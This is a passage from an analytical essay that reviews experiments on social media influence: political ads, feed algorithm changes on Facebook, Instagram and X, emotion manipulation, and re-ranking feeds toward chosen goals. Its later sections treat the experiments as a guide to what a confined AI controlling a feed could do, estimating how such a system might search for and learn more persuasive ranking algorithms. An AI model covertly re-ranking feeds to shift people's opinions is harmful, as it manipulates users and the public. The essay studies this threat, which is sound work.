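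A Democratic-aligned campaign in 2020 came closer to that. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied its eight-month, $8.9 million programme of anti-Trump social media ads, aimed at two million persuadable voters in five battleground states. A random control group was not targeted. The programme had no detectable effect on overall turnout, but turnout rose by an estimated 0.4 points among Biden leaners and fell by 0.3 points among Trump leaners. The 0.7-point gap was barely statistically significant (p = 0.036), and turnout records show who voted but not for whom. If the gap is real, it is similar in size to the effects of Facebook's election-day message, but it cost far more to produce.

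*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The researchers used software to record the Facebook ads that participants saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election, then matched the participants to voting records. Some of the ads, including ones bought by a Russian propaganda operation, urged people to boycott the election or gave false information about voting. Turnout was 1.86 percentage points lower among people who saw such ads, after adjustment for 35 characteristics. Among non-white voters in battleground counties where minorities were the majority, the ads' main targets, the estimated difference was 17.3 points.

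Nobody assigned these ads at random. Advertisers and Facebook's software chose who saw them, using what they knew about each person, and could easily have picked people who were already less likely to vote. Kim and colleagues' argument that people cannot choose which ads they see addresses only self-selection. The results passed a check against 2012 turnout, but turnout did not differ significantly between people who saw the suppression ads and people who saw no political ads. An effect of 17 points from a few ads would also be more than 40 times as large as the effect of Facebook's election-day message.

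The paper's estimate of 4.7 million lost votes is 1.86% of about 250 million people, roughly the entire voting-age population. The estimate therefore assumes that every adult in the country saw the ads.

### Votes per $1,000

The 2020 experiment could not exclude the possibility that the ads were a good investment. Allcott and colleagues work this out as follows, where a net vote is one vote added to a party's lead:

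1. The average partisan on Facebook saw 55 more presidential ads for their own party than for the other over the six weeks.
2. At $25.10 per thousand ads, this cost about $1.39 per person.
3. Seeing the ads gained the person's party an estimated 0.020 net votes, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.042.
4. Dividing by $1.39 gives about 14 net votes per $1,000, and an upper limit of 30.

A study of television ads had estimated about six votes per $1,000, well below this limit. Ads that matched that rate would have gained only 0.8 net votes per 100 people, because the campaigns spent so little on each person, and the experiment was too small to detect an effect that small. The limit also depends on which ads count as presidential, and it rises to 77 net votes per $1,000 under the narrower definition.

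For donations, the upper limit is $2,208 per $1,000 spent, so the ads might have raised more than they cost. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers describe the ads' political impact as minimal at most, but say their low cost may have made them worthwhile.

### Why advertisers rarely know what their ads achieve

Companies that sell goods face the same difficulty, even though they can count their sales. The economists Randall Lewis and Justin Rao explained why in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015). The following example uses numbers close to theirs.

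A retailer's customers spend $7 each on average during a campaign, but most buy nothing and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation of spending is $75. The ads cost 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as profit before advertising costs. To earn a 25% return, the ads must produce 17.5 cents of profit per person, which means 35 cents of extra sales. That is a 5% rise in sales, but less than 0.005 standard deviations.

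Suppose the retailer shows the ads to a million people and withholds them from another million. The standard error of the difference in sales is $75 × √(2/1,000,000), or about 10.6 cents. If the measured difference is 35 cents, the 95% interval runs from about 14 to 56 cents, which corresponds to a return between a 49% loss and a 99% gain. To distinguish a 25% return from breaking even, the retailer would need about 18 million people in each group.

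Real experiments also gave imprecise estimates of the return on advertising. Lewis and Rao analysed 25 of them, most of which reached millions of people, and the median confidence interval for the return was over 100 percentage points wide.

Many advertisers therefore rely on correlations between advertising and sales, which can be very misleading. The online marketplace eBay was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on search ads, and such correlations implied returns of more than 1,000%. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis tested the ads' actual effect in experiments published in 2015. When eBay stopped buying ads on searches that included its own name, 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the ordinary search results just below, because people who search for "eBay" already intend to go there.

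The researchers then switched off eBay's other Google ads in randomly chosen parts of the United States. Sales hardly changed, and the estimated return on these ads was −63%, with an interval from −124% to −3%. The ads brought in some new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on clicks from regular customers, who would have bought anyway.

A very large platform can detect smaller effects than eBay or a political campaign can, because it can put 18 million users in each group of an experiment at almost no cost and see what all of them do on its site. It could find effects of 0.005 SD that its advertisers would never notice.

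## Switching feed algorithms off and on: Facebook, Instagram and X

The ad-removal experiment by Allcott and colleagues was part of a larger project on the 2020 US election, in which Meta worked with academics to change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. Other experiments in the project changed the feed itself. If a feed's algorithm strongly influences what people believe, we might expect turning it off to change their beliefs.

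According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who evaluated the collaboration, judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta's influence over the agenda had made the researchers less independent.

### Three changes to the feed

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed some participants the newest posts first for three months, while the others kept the ordinary algorithmic feed. The experiment included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

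People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw about 15% more political content and over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, but only about half as much uncivil content. They also saw more content from sources with ideologically mixed audiences, according to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023). Yet the researchers detected no effect on political knowledge, turnout, affective polarization or polarization over issues.

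Another experiment removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds, also for three months. The participants came from a pool of 193,880 people who joined after Meta advertised the research to 14.6 million users. Without reshares, people saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, and spent about 5% less time on Facebook. They also knew less about recent news, although it is unclear whether this holds for Facebook users in general. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

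Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the common worry that social media surrounds people with others who agree with them. In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, they spent three months lowering the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning in the treatment group's feeds. On a typical day, people in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while people in the treatment group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources.

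This experiment changed the political mix of people's feeds far more than the others did:

| Facebook feed | From like-minded sources | From sources on the other side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources pushed down | 36.2% | 27.9% |

The chronological feed and the removal of reshares barely changed the balance between the two sides, so it isn't very surprising that they did not affect polarization. The like-minded experiment is a better test, and its results were also null. Seven of its eight main estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, including the one for affective polarization. The eighth, for views of the candidates, was not statistically significant. It was 0.056 SD towards more partisan views, the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would predict. Nyhan and colleagues could rule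 out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight.

They suggest several reasons. For the median user, only about 7% of posts were about politics and about 7% were news. People also got information from television, friends and other websites, so even a large change on Facebook changed only a small part of what they heard. People in the treatment group were also more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the cut.

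Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because they thought increasing it would be unethical, but they acknowledge that an increase might have a larger effect. A hostile ranking system could increase it anyway, so the study may understate what such a system could do.

### Paying people to leave

In all three feed experiments, people stayed on the platform and kept the same friends. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) instead paid people to stay off it. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off for the six weeks before election day. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for the first week, so the two groups differed for five weeks.

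Most people who were paid to stay off the platform did so. About 90% of participants had used it on a given day before the experiment, and this fell to between 15% and 20% in the group paid to stay off. The researchers scaled up their estimates to show the effect of leaving completely.

Leaving Facebook reduced political participation by 0.17 standard deviations (SD), mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. It also reduced knowledge of recent news by about 0.10 SD. A later experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, also found that people who left knew less about the news. In the American experiment, people who left Facebook may have become slightly better at spotting false stories, but that result was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

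Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization only slightly, by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.062 to almost exactly zero. Even the largest reduction in that range equals only about three years of the long-term growth in affective polarization. The study ruled out effects on turnout larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

Leaving Facebook cut Trump's lead over Biden in participants' votes by an estimated 2.6 points (interval 0.5 to 4.6). This narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance to account for testing many outcomes. An effect of that size could decide a close election. One reason to doubt it is that participants' opinions of Trump barely moved, and the usual link between opinions and votes implies a change in the lead of only about 0.8 points.

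The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and only 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to leave for $150. People who would not leave for that amount might be the ones Facebook influences most. And the experiment removed individuals from a platform that everyone else still used, so it cannot show what would happen if Facebook disappeared and news outlets and campaigns had to adapt.

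### The emergency measures

The ordinary feed was changing while the researchers studied it. Around the 2020 election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's algorithm, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that these changes altered the control group's feed and that Guess and colleagues did not report them.

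Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to count how often Facebook users saw articles from more than a thousand news outlets. After election day, untrustworthy outlets' share of views fell by about 24% and stayed lower until March 2021. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Some of that gap may have come from the emergency measures rather than Facebook's normal algorithm.

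Suppose the measures cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% from election day onwards, a little over half of the experiment, and did nothing to the chronological feed. A rough calculation suggests that without the measures, the algorithmic feed would still have had less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but by about 32% instead of 41%. However, the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge of false stories around the election could have made their 24% too high.

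Guess and colleagues had written that the results might have been different with another ranking system. That answers part of the objection, since an experiment on one algorithm can't show the effects of all of them. Bagchi and colleagues reply that the problem is more specific, because the comparison changed partway through and readers did not know.

The objection weakens the null results on attitudes less than it weakens the claim that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation. Still, those null results apply to an algorithm that emergency measures had temporarily improved. The problem affects the reshares and like-minded experiments less, because both groups in each experiment had an algorithmic feed and the emergency measures presumably applied to both.

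More generally, a company that knows researchers are studying its algorithm could make the algorithm look better during the study. Bagchi and colleagues do not show that Meta did this, but the public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took place or what each one did.

### Turning X's algorithm on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did not depend on the company's cooperation. In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. "Following" showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. "For you", the default, used an algorithm that reordered those posts, hid some of them and added posts from accounts the user did not follow. The researchers could therefore run the experiment by paying people to use one feed or the other.

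In July 2023, the researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each of them to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had previously used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological one. Because the researchers randomised within both groups, they could measure the effect of turning the algorithm off for the first group and on for the second.

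The table shows the effect of each switch, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their existing feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on (95% interval) | Algorithm turned off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Thinks the investigations into Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
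| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |

None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant. The policy priorities were issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The Trump question was about the criminal investigations then under way. Volodymyr Zelensky is the president of Ukraine.

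Turning the algorithm on moved a combined index of all the questions about policy and current events by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Partisanship and affective polarization did not shift, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out changes of more than about 0.04 SD.

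The two effects probably differ, although one being significant and the other not does not prove it. If turning the algorithm off undid the effect of turning it on, the two effects on the index would add up to zero. They add up to about 0.14 SD, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24 based on the published figures.

### How the effect could outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts that people follow. They collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed, using a browser extension, and also recorded which accounts people followed at the end. Their explanation has four steps:

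1. The algorithm shows people different accounts. Posts from political activists made up 27% of the algorithmic feed and 21% of the chronological one. Posts from news organisations fell from 27% to 11%.
2. Some people follow the accounts they discover. Turning the algorithm on increased the following of conservative activists by 0.18 SD (interval 0.05 to 0.32), with no detectable change for liberal accounts.
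3. Those accounts then appear in the chronological feed as well. Among people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm, the chronological feed contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than it did among people who had never switched (interval 2.6 to 15.5).
4. People rarely undo these choices. Users who moved from the algorithmic to the chronological feed went on following the same kinds of accounts as those who did not move.

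The algorithm's political tilt was slight. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose from 32% to 33%. The algorithm promoted liberal activists about as much as conservative ones. So the lopsided result in step 2 came partly from what users chose to do with fairly mixed suggestions.

An experiment that only turns an algorithm off would miss an effect of this kind. Suppose 40% of a group of 2,000 people held a certain opinion when they joined a platform. Over the years, the algorithm led them to follow new accounts, and those accounts raised the figure to 45%. Researchers now give half of these people a chronological feed. People in that half still see posts from the same accounts, so 45% of them still hold the opinion, the same as in the other half. The researchers find no effect, although the algorithm changed the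 minds of 100 people.

Opinions could also persist without followed accounts reinforcing them. Someone who has come to distrust Zelensky won't necessarily start trusting him again when the critical posts stop. In both cases, shutting down a ranking system would not undo its earlier influence.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete because nobody turned the algorithm on for a group, turned it off again and then checked their opinions. The evidence for steps 2 and 3 comes from people who had just started using the algorithm, and the evidence for step 4 from people who had used it before the experiment. Following also seems too rare to account for the whole shift, since the algorithm raised the share of people following any conservative account by only 3.7 points, while views of Zelensky moved by 7.4 points. Some people who already followed such accounts may have followed more of them,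 but seeing the algorithm's posts every day for seven weeks probably also affected opinions directly.

#### Whether this explains the Facebook results

Gauthier and colleagues think the same mechanism helps explain why turning off Meta's algorithms had no political effect. They may be right, since Facebook users in 2020 had years of earlier exposure, and Nyhan and colleagues say their experiment could not capture the effects of that exposure. But Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that results differed between newer and longer-standing users, and one might expect a difference if earlier exposure were hiding a large effect. Facebook's feed also consisted mostly of posts from friends, pages and groups that people had already chosen, so it had fewer chances to introduce them to strangers.

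In the deactivation study, people who left Facebook lost the accounts they followed along with the algorithm. If those accounts had been continually influencing their opinions, five weeks away should have weakened the effect. The possible drop in Trump's lead fits this, but the tiny changes in most other attitudes do not. Those attitudes may already have been firmly held, or Facebook may never have had much influence on them.

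Part of the disagreement may come from what the studies measured. The Meta experiments looked mostly at polarization, or how far apart the two parties' supporters were. If everyone moves a little to the right, Republicans move away from the centre and Democrats towards it, so measured polarization can stay the same. Leaving Facebook increased polarization over issues among strong Democrats and may have reduced it among strong Republicans. Allcott and colleagues note that both changes could mean people's views were becoming more pro-Democratic. Neither the X experiment nor any of the Meta experiments found a significant effect on affective polarization, the one attitude they all measured.

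### How much weight the X result can bear

The intervals for the individual questions come close to zero. The true effect on views of the Trump investigations could be under one point or about ten. With about 600 people in each group, the estimate for that question had to reach about 4.7 points to be statistically significant, and it was 5.5. As in the petition example near the start, estimates that only just pass the threshold tend to be too high. The combined index is better evidence, because an effect that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004). So the algorithm probably moved opinions, but perhaps by less than the headline figures.

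The effect also comes from an unusual group, the quarter of X's users who had chosen the chronological feed over the default "For you" feed. They were somewhat older and more educated than the rest and used X more for serious news. The results held when the researchers reweighted this group to resemble other users, but reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as a desire to control what one reads. Many had probably also tried the algorithm before rejecting it, so the experiment measured something closer to a return to the algorithm than a first encounter. The effect on newcomers could be larger or smaller.

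Participants reported their own attitudes and knew which feed they were using. That knowledge seems unlikely to have made them say they disliked Zelensky, especially as the researchers had not told them what results to expect. The accounts people followed are stronger evidence because the researchers collected that data directly, though for fewer than half of the participants. The study did not measure votes, donations or any other political act off the platform, and a change of 0.12 SD in opinions about current events could easily have no effect on how people vote.

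These results come from one platform in one summer. Elon Musk had bought Twitter the previous autumn and did not publicly endorse Trump until July 2024. X can also change its algorithm at any time. In *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of expert reactions from Science Media Centre Spain, Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid says the results could be different today or in another political culture.

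Another of the experts, Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome, thinks the rightward shift was a by-product of algorithms designed to hold people's attention, because the political posts that did this best in the United States in 2023 happened to lean conservative. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, which fits his explanation. Research had also found that Twitter's first feed algorithm, introduced in 2016, favoured right-wing content years before Musk owned the company. If Quattrociocchi is right, an algorithm built to keep people scrolling moved their opinions by about a tenth of a standard deviation in seven weeks, and one built to change opinions might move them further.

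## Re-ranking feeds towards a chosen goal

If X's algorithm moved people's opinions, it probably did so by accident. Some researchers have chosen a specific change in how people think or feel, then rearranged those people's real feeds to try to produce it. Of all the experiments on feeds, these come closest to what a confined AI might do if it controlled one.

An ordinary feed aims at engagement. It promotes posts that people are likely to click on, like or share. These reactions are at best an indirect guide to what people say they value, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. (The first author is Ziv Epstein, not the Robert Epstein of the search experiments.)

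### Facebook's emotion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook experimented on the feeds of 689,003 users, who had agreed only to its general data policy. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. Facebook omitted some of friends' positive posts from one group's feeds and some of their negative posts from another's. Each time a user loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted, depending on the user's ID. Two control groups had a matching share of posts omitted at random.

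The researchers then counted the emotional words in people's own status updates. Compared with the control groups, the changes per thousand words were:

| Posts withheld | Positive words | Negative words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Negative | +0.6 | −0.7 |

About 620,000 of the users posted something that week, and they wrote about 200 words each on average. Withholding positive posts therefore removed about one positive word from what every five people wrote. The largest of the four effects is 0.02 SD. The paper reports the smallest as 0.001, but its test statistic implies about 0.01, so 0.001 is probably a misprint.

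People also wrote 3.3% fewer words when Facebook withheld positive posts, and 0.3% fewer when it withheld negative ones.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock conclude that emotions spread through the network. But they measured words, and someone whose friends all sound cheerful may write cheerfully without feeling any better. They argue that imitation can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words. I don't think this follows: a feed with fewer negative posts has a larger share of positive ones for people to imitate.

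They also argue that tiny effects matter at Facebook's scale, where even the smallest would mean hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. Facebook's election-day message is a good example of small effects adding up, since an election depends on the total number of votes, whereas nothing comparable depends on the total number of cheerful words.

The journal later published an expression of concern. Its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent. A platform can run such an experiment without its users knowing, and the public learned of this one because the researchers published it.

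### Moving partisan hostility up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) asked people about their feelings directly, and they did not need a platform's help. Their paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in 2025. The experiment worked like this:

1. When a participant opened the "For you" feed on X, a browser extension intercepted the batch of about 35 posts that X had sent and passed it to the researchers' server.
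2. A small language model picked out the posts about politics.
3. A larger model, GPT-3.5, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post. They included whether it expressed dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the other party. A post with at least four yeses counted as hostile.
4. The server changed the order of the posts and sent them back to the screen. This took about three seconds, and the control groups had the same delay.

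In one experiment, the server moved hostile posts down the feed, and those with higher scores further down. In a parallel experiment, it added a hostile post at a random position roughly every 30 posts. It took the added posts from those that X had recommended in the previous day to other participants who supported the same party.

Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that the team had not removed anything. But participants whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower saw 91% fewer of them, because few people scroll that far. As with the search results, ranking posts low enough had nearly the same effect as deleting them.

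The table compares each treatment group with its own control group. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Warmth and anger are scored from 0 to 100.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
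| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |

The feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days of the ten-day experiment, so a shift of about two degrees followed one week of treatment. Piccardi and colleagues compare this with about three years of the long-term growth in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

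Both next-day results barely reach statistical significance, so they are probably somewhat too high. But two separate experiments moved people in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. The combined gap of 4.6 degrees would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand, so the effect is probably real.

Participants do not seem to have guessed what was happening. About 74% said the extension had not affected their experience of X. When the researchers trained a program to tell from these answers whether someone's feed had been altered, it did no better than chance.

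The two treatments changed the feed by very different amounts. Participants saw about 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were hostile before the treatment. Moving hostile posts down removed about 15 of these, while the other treatment added about four. If the estimates were exact, each added post would have had more than four times the effect of each removed one. The added posts came from the 100 most hostile posts available, so each may have had a larger effect. But the intervals are wide, and the difference in effect per post could easily be noise.

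Making people like the other party less did not detectably change their other political attitudes. The researchers measured seven, including support for partisan violence and for undemocratic practices, and found no significant change in any of them after correcting for the number of tests. The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in the final survey either. Piccardi and colleagues infer from this that the emotional effects were short-lived, but in that survey participants reported how often they had felt each emotion over the past week, rather than how angry or sad they felt at that moment.

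The participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political, a condition that excluded about a quarter of those screened. The researchers did not follow them beyond the day after the experiment. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn, in a commentary quoted in Beckwith's news summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, that findings from one platform may not hold for another, or for the same platform a few years later.

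### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested more algorithms on more people for longer. They held a competition for algorithms that might improve relations between political opponents or inform people better, chose three winners and added two of their own. A browser extension applied them to Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. The sample was 9,386 people, including a control group of 2,729 who kept their ordinary feeds.

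The main measure of affective polarization combined how warmly people felt towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends from it. The table shows each algorithm's effect on this measure, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Algorithm | What it did | Effect in SD (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) |
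| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that broke party stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) |
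| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
| All five together | | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) |

The overall reduction in the polarization index, about 0.03 SD, is statistically significant. As part of this, the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties fell by 1.5 degrees, but that fall is not significant on its own (interval −3.0 to +0.1). Stray and colleagues equate the 1.5 degrees to two and a half years of growth in polarization. At the rate of 0.021 SD a year used for the ad-removal experiment, the change in the full index is closer to 15 months of growth.

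The study had ten main outcomes. If the algorithms had no effect and the outcomes were independent, a result at least this strong would still appear in at least one of the ten about one time in five. All five algorithms moved polarization in the same direction, but they shared a control group, so all five would have looked good if that group had become slightly more polarized by chance. The earlier experiment on X is better evidence for the result because it found a similar one.

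The effect may also have come mainly from X. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before the treatment, the reduction was only 0.015 SD and not significant, although the data cannot show that the effect was smaller for them than for the rest.

Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. The evidence for little or no effect is strongest for wellbeing, where the interval excludes changes larger than about 0.04 SD. News knowledge didn't change significantly even though one algorithm filled people's feeds with news, but the interval runs from −0.11 to +0.07, so a modest effect in either direction is possible. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 19 seconds a day more on X, so a feed designed for something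 other than engagement doesn't necessarily drive people away.

#### Who stayed, and how much of their feed changed

Many people left the experiment. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. The survey just before the election drew 5,700 responses, and the last, in January, drew 3,739. People left the treatment and control groups at similar rates, so the comparison is probably fair. But the result comes from people who were willing to keep a researcher's software on their computer for months in return for a few dollars.

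The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and most social media use is on phones. At least 30% of each participant's use had to be on a computer. About half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, yet the extension recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes a day across the three sites. The algorithms therefore controlled a small part of what most participants saw.

The 0.03 SD effect looks more impressive when compared with paying people to leave Facebook altogether for five weeks, which reduced affective polarization by about the same amount. The effect is also too small for the experiment on like-minded posts to have detected, so that experiment's null result does not contradict it.

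Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform made the change itself, for three reasons:

- The platform could change feeds on phones as well.
- People affect each other. Someone who becomes less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, which would change what their friends see even if the friends' own algorithms stayed the same.
- Writers, journalists and politicians would have a reason to produce whatever the new algorithm promoted.

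There is some evidence for the second. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain as a natural experiment and found that rain in one city changed the emotional tone of Facebook posts there, and also of posts by friends in other cities where it was dry. An experiment that assigns individuals at random misses most of this spread, because nearly all of a participant's friends are outside it.

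All three arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured how much they would add. The third could even work the other way, because once writers know that an algorithm rewards compassion, some will learn to sound compassionate while attacking the other party.

### Whether the effect builds up

A shift of two degrees in a week would be alarming if it continued, because it would add up to about 100 degrees in a year. Together, the two experiments give a rough idea of whether the shift continues at that rate.

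The "six months" of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge covers the whole project. The algorithms started between early September and October, and the two surveys that measured their effects took place in the weeks before the election and the inauguration, so people had seen altered feeds for about 24 to 136 days when they answered.

| | Hostility experiment on X | Prosocial Ranking Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
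| Days of altered feed | 7 | 24 to 136 |
| Average minutes a day | 44 | 8.5 |
| Total hours | 5 | 3 to 19 |
| Shift in degrees | 2.1 to 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Degrees per day | 0.30 to 0.35 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Degrees per hour | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

The effect per day was at least five times smaller in the longer experiment. Much of that gap disappears per hour, because participants in the longer experiment spent much less time on altered feeds. The comparison slightly overstates the longer experiment's effect, since about half of the change in its index came from people feeling less warm towards their own party, which the experiment on X did not count.

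By a rough count, the average survey response in the longer experiment came about ten weeks into the treatment. If the effect had grown steadily with hours of exposure, at the rate Piccardi and colleagues found on X, it would have been about 4 degrees by then. The measured effect was 1.5 degrees, and the upper end of its interval was 3.0, which suggests that the effect levels off. However, the rate from X is so uncertain that steady growth remains possible. The experiments also used different algorithms, and one set may have been weaker.

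Stray and colleagues also think the effect they measured would hold steady for as long as the algorithms ran, because in the industry's experience users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. Feelings about a political party may not follow the same timetable as scrolling habits. The biased-search experiment on Trump and Clinton offers some independent support for their view, since its third search added almost nothing to the effect of the second.

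Neither experiment measured what happened after the feeds returned to normal. If people had started following new accounts during the experiment, as users of X's algorithm did, part of the effect might have remained.

### Other goals, and systems that learn

The algorithms in these experiments were fairly crude. Their designers decided in advance which kinds of posts they expected to change people's feelings, and the software selected those posts without measuring whether they worked. The researchers could also rearrange only the few dozen posts that a platform had just sent, or add some from a limited stock, while the platform can choose from everything its users write.

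A platform could improve on this by testing many algorithms and keeping the best. The gap in how warmly people rate the two parties has a standard deviation of 35 degrees, so an experimenter would need about 19,000 people per algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-degree difference between two algorithms, or fewer after adjusting for people's earlier answers. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had about 1,400 per algorithm. A platform with hundreds of millions of users could run thousands of such comparisons.

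How much an AI would gain from searching for better ranking algorithms depends on how much algorithms differ in effectiveness, which nobody knows. The five results in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge vary no more than chance would produce if all five algorithms worked equally well. But the algorithms were all well-meant ideas from researchers who had read the same literature, so they may be a poor guide to what a wider search would find.

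Learning what works on each individual would be harder. A feed can learn what someone clicks on because it sees every click, but it can't see how warmly they feel towards Republicans. Piccardi and colleagues asked by placing short surveys in the feed, and their participants, who were paid, answered about 13 questions each on the other party in ten days. That is very little data for working out which posts change one person's mind. A system could try to infer feelings from what people write, as Facebook did in 2012, but 200 words a week is not much to go on either. It would probably have to learn from millions of people and apply the lessons to similar ones. The experiment on X found no significant differences in response between parties or demographic groups, so there is no sign yet of the variation that such a system would exploit, though the samples were too small to rule it out. (A later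 section covers the theoretical work on recommenders that learn to change their users.)

The choice of goal may matter more. Almost any goal is technically possible. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people re-rank their own feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. But this doesn't show that sorting posts by a value changes anyone's mind. Both political experiments tried to change how Americans felt about the two main parties during a presidential campaign, when most participants had held those feelings for years and were hearing about politics from many other sources. The search experiments had their largest effects on opinions of candidates people knew almost nothing about. If feeds work the same way, re-ranking might influence opinions of an unfamiliar person, company or proposal much more, but none of these experiments tested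 that.

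## Broadcasting and censorship: influence over years and whole populations

Most of the feed experiments found small effects, but a serious objection to relying on them is that they lasted weeks or months and changed what a few thousand scattered people saw. A real channel can influence all its users at once for years, including politicians and journalists whose words reach people who never use it.

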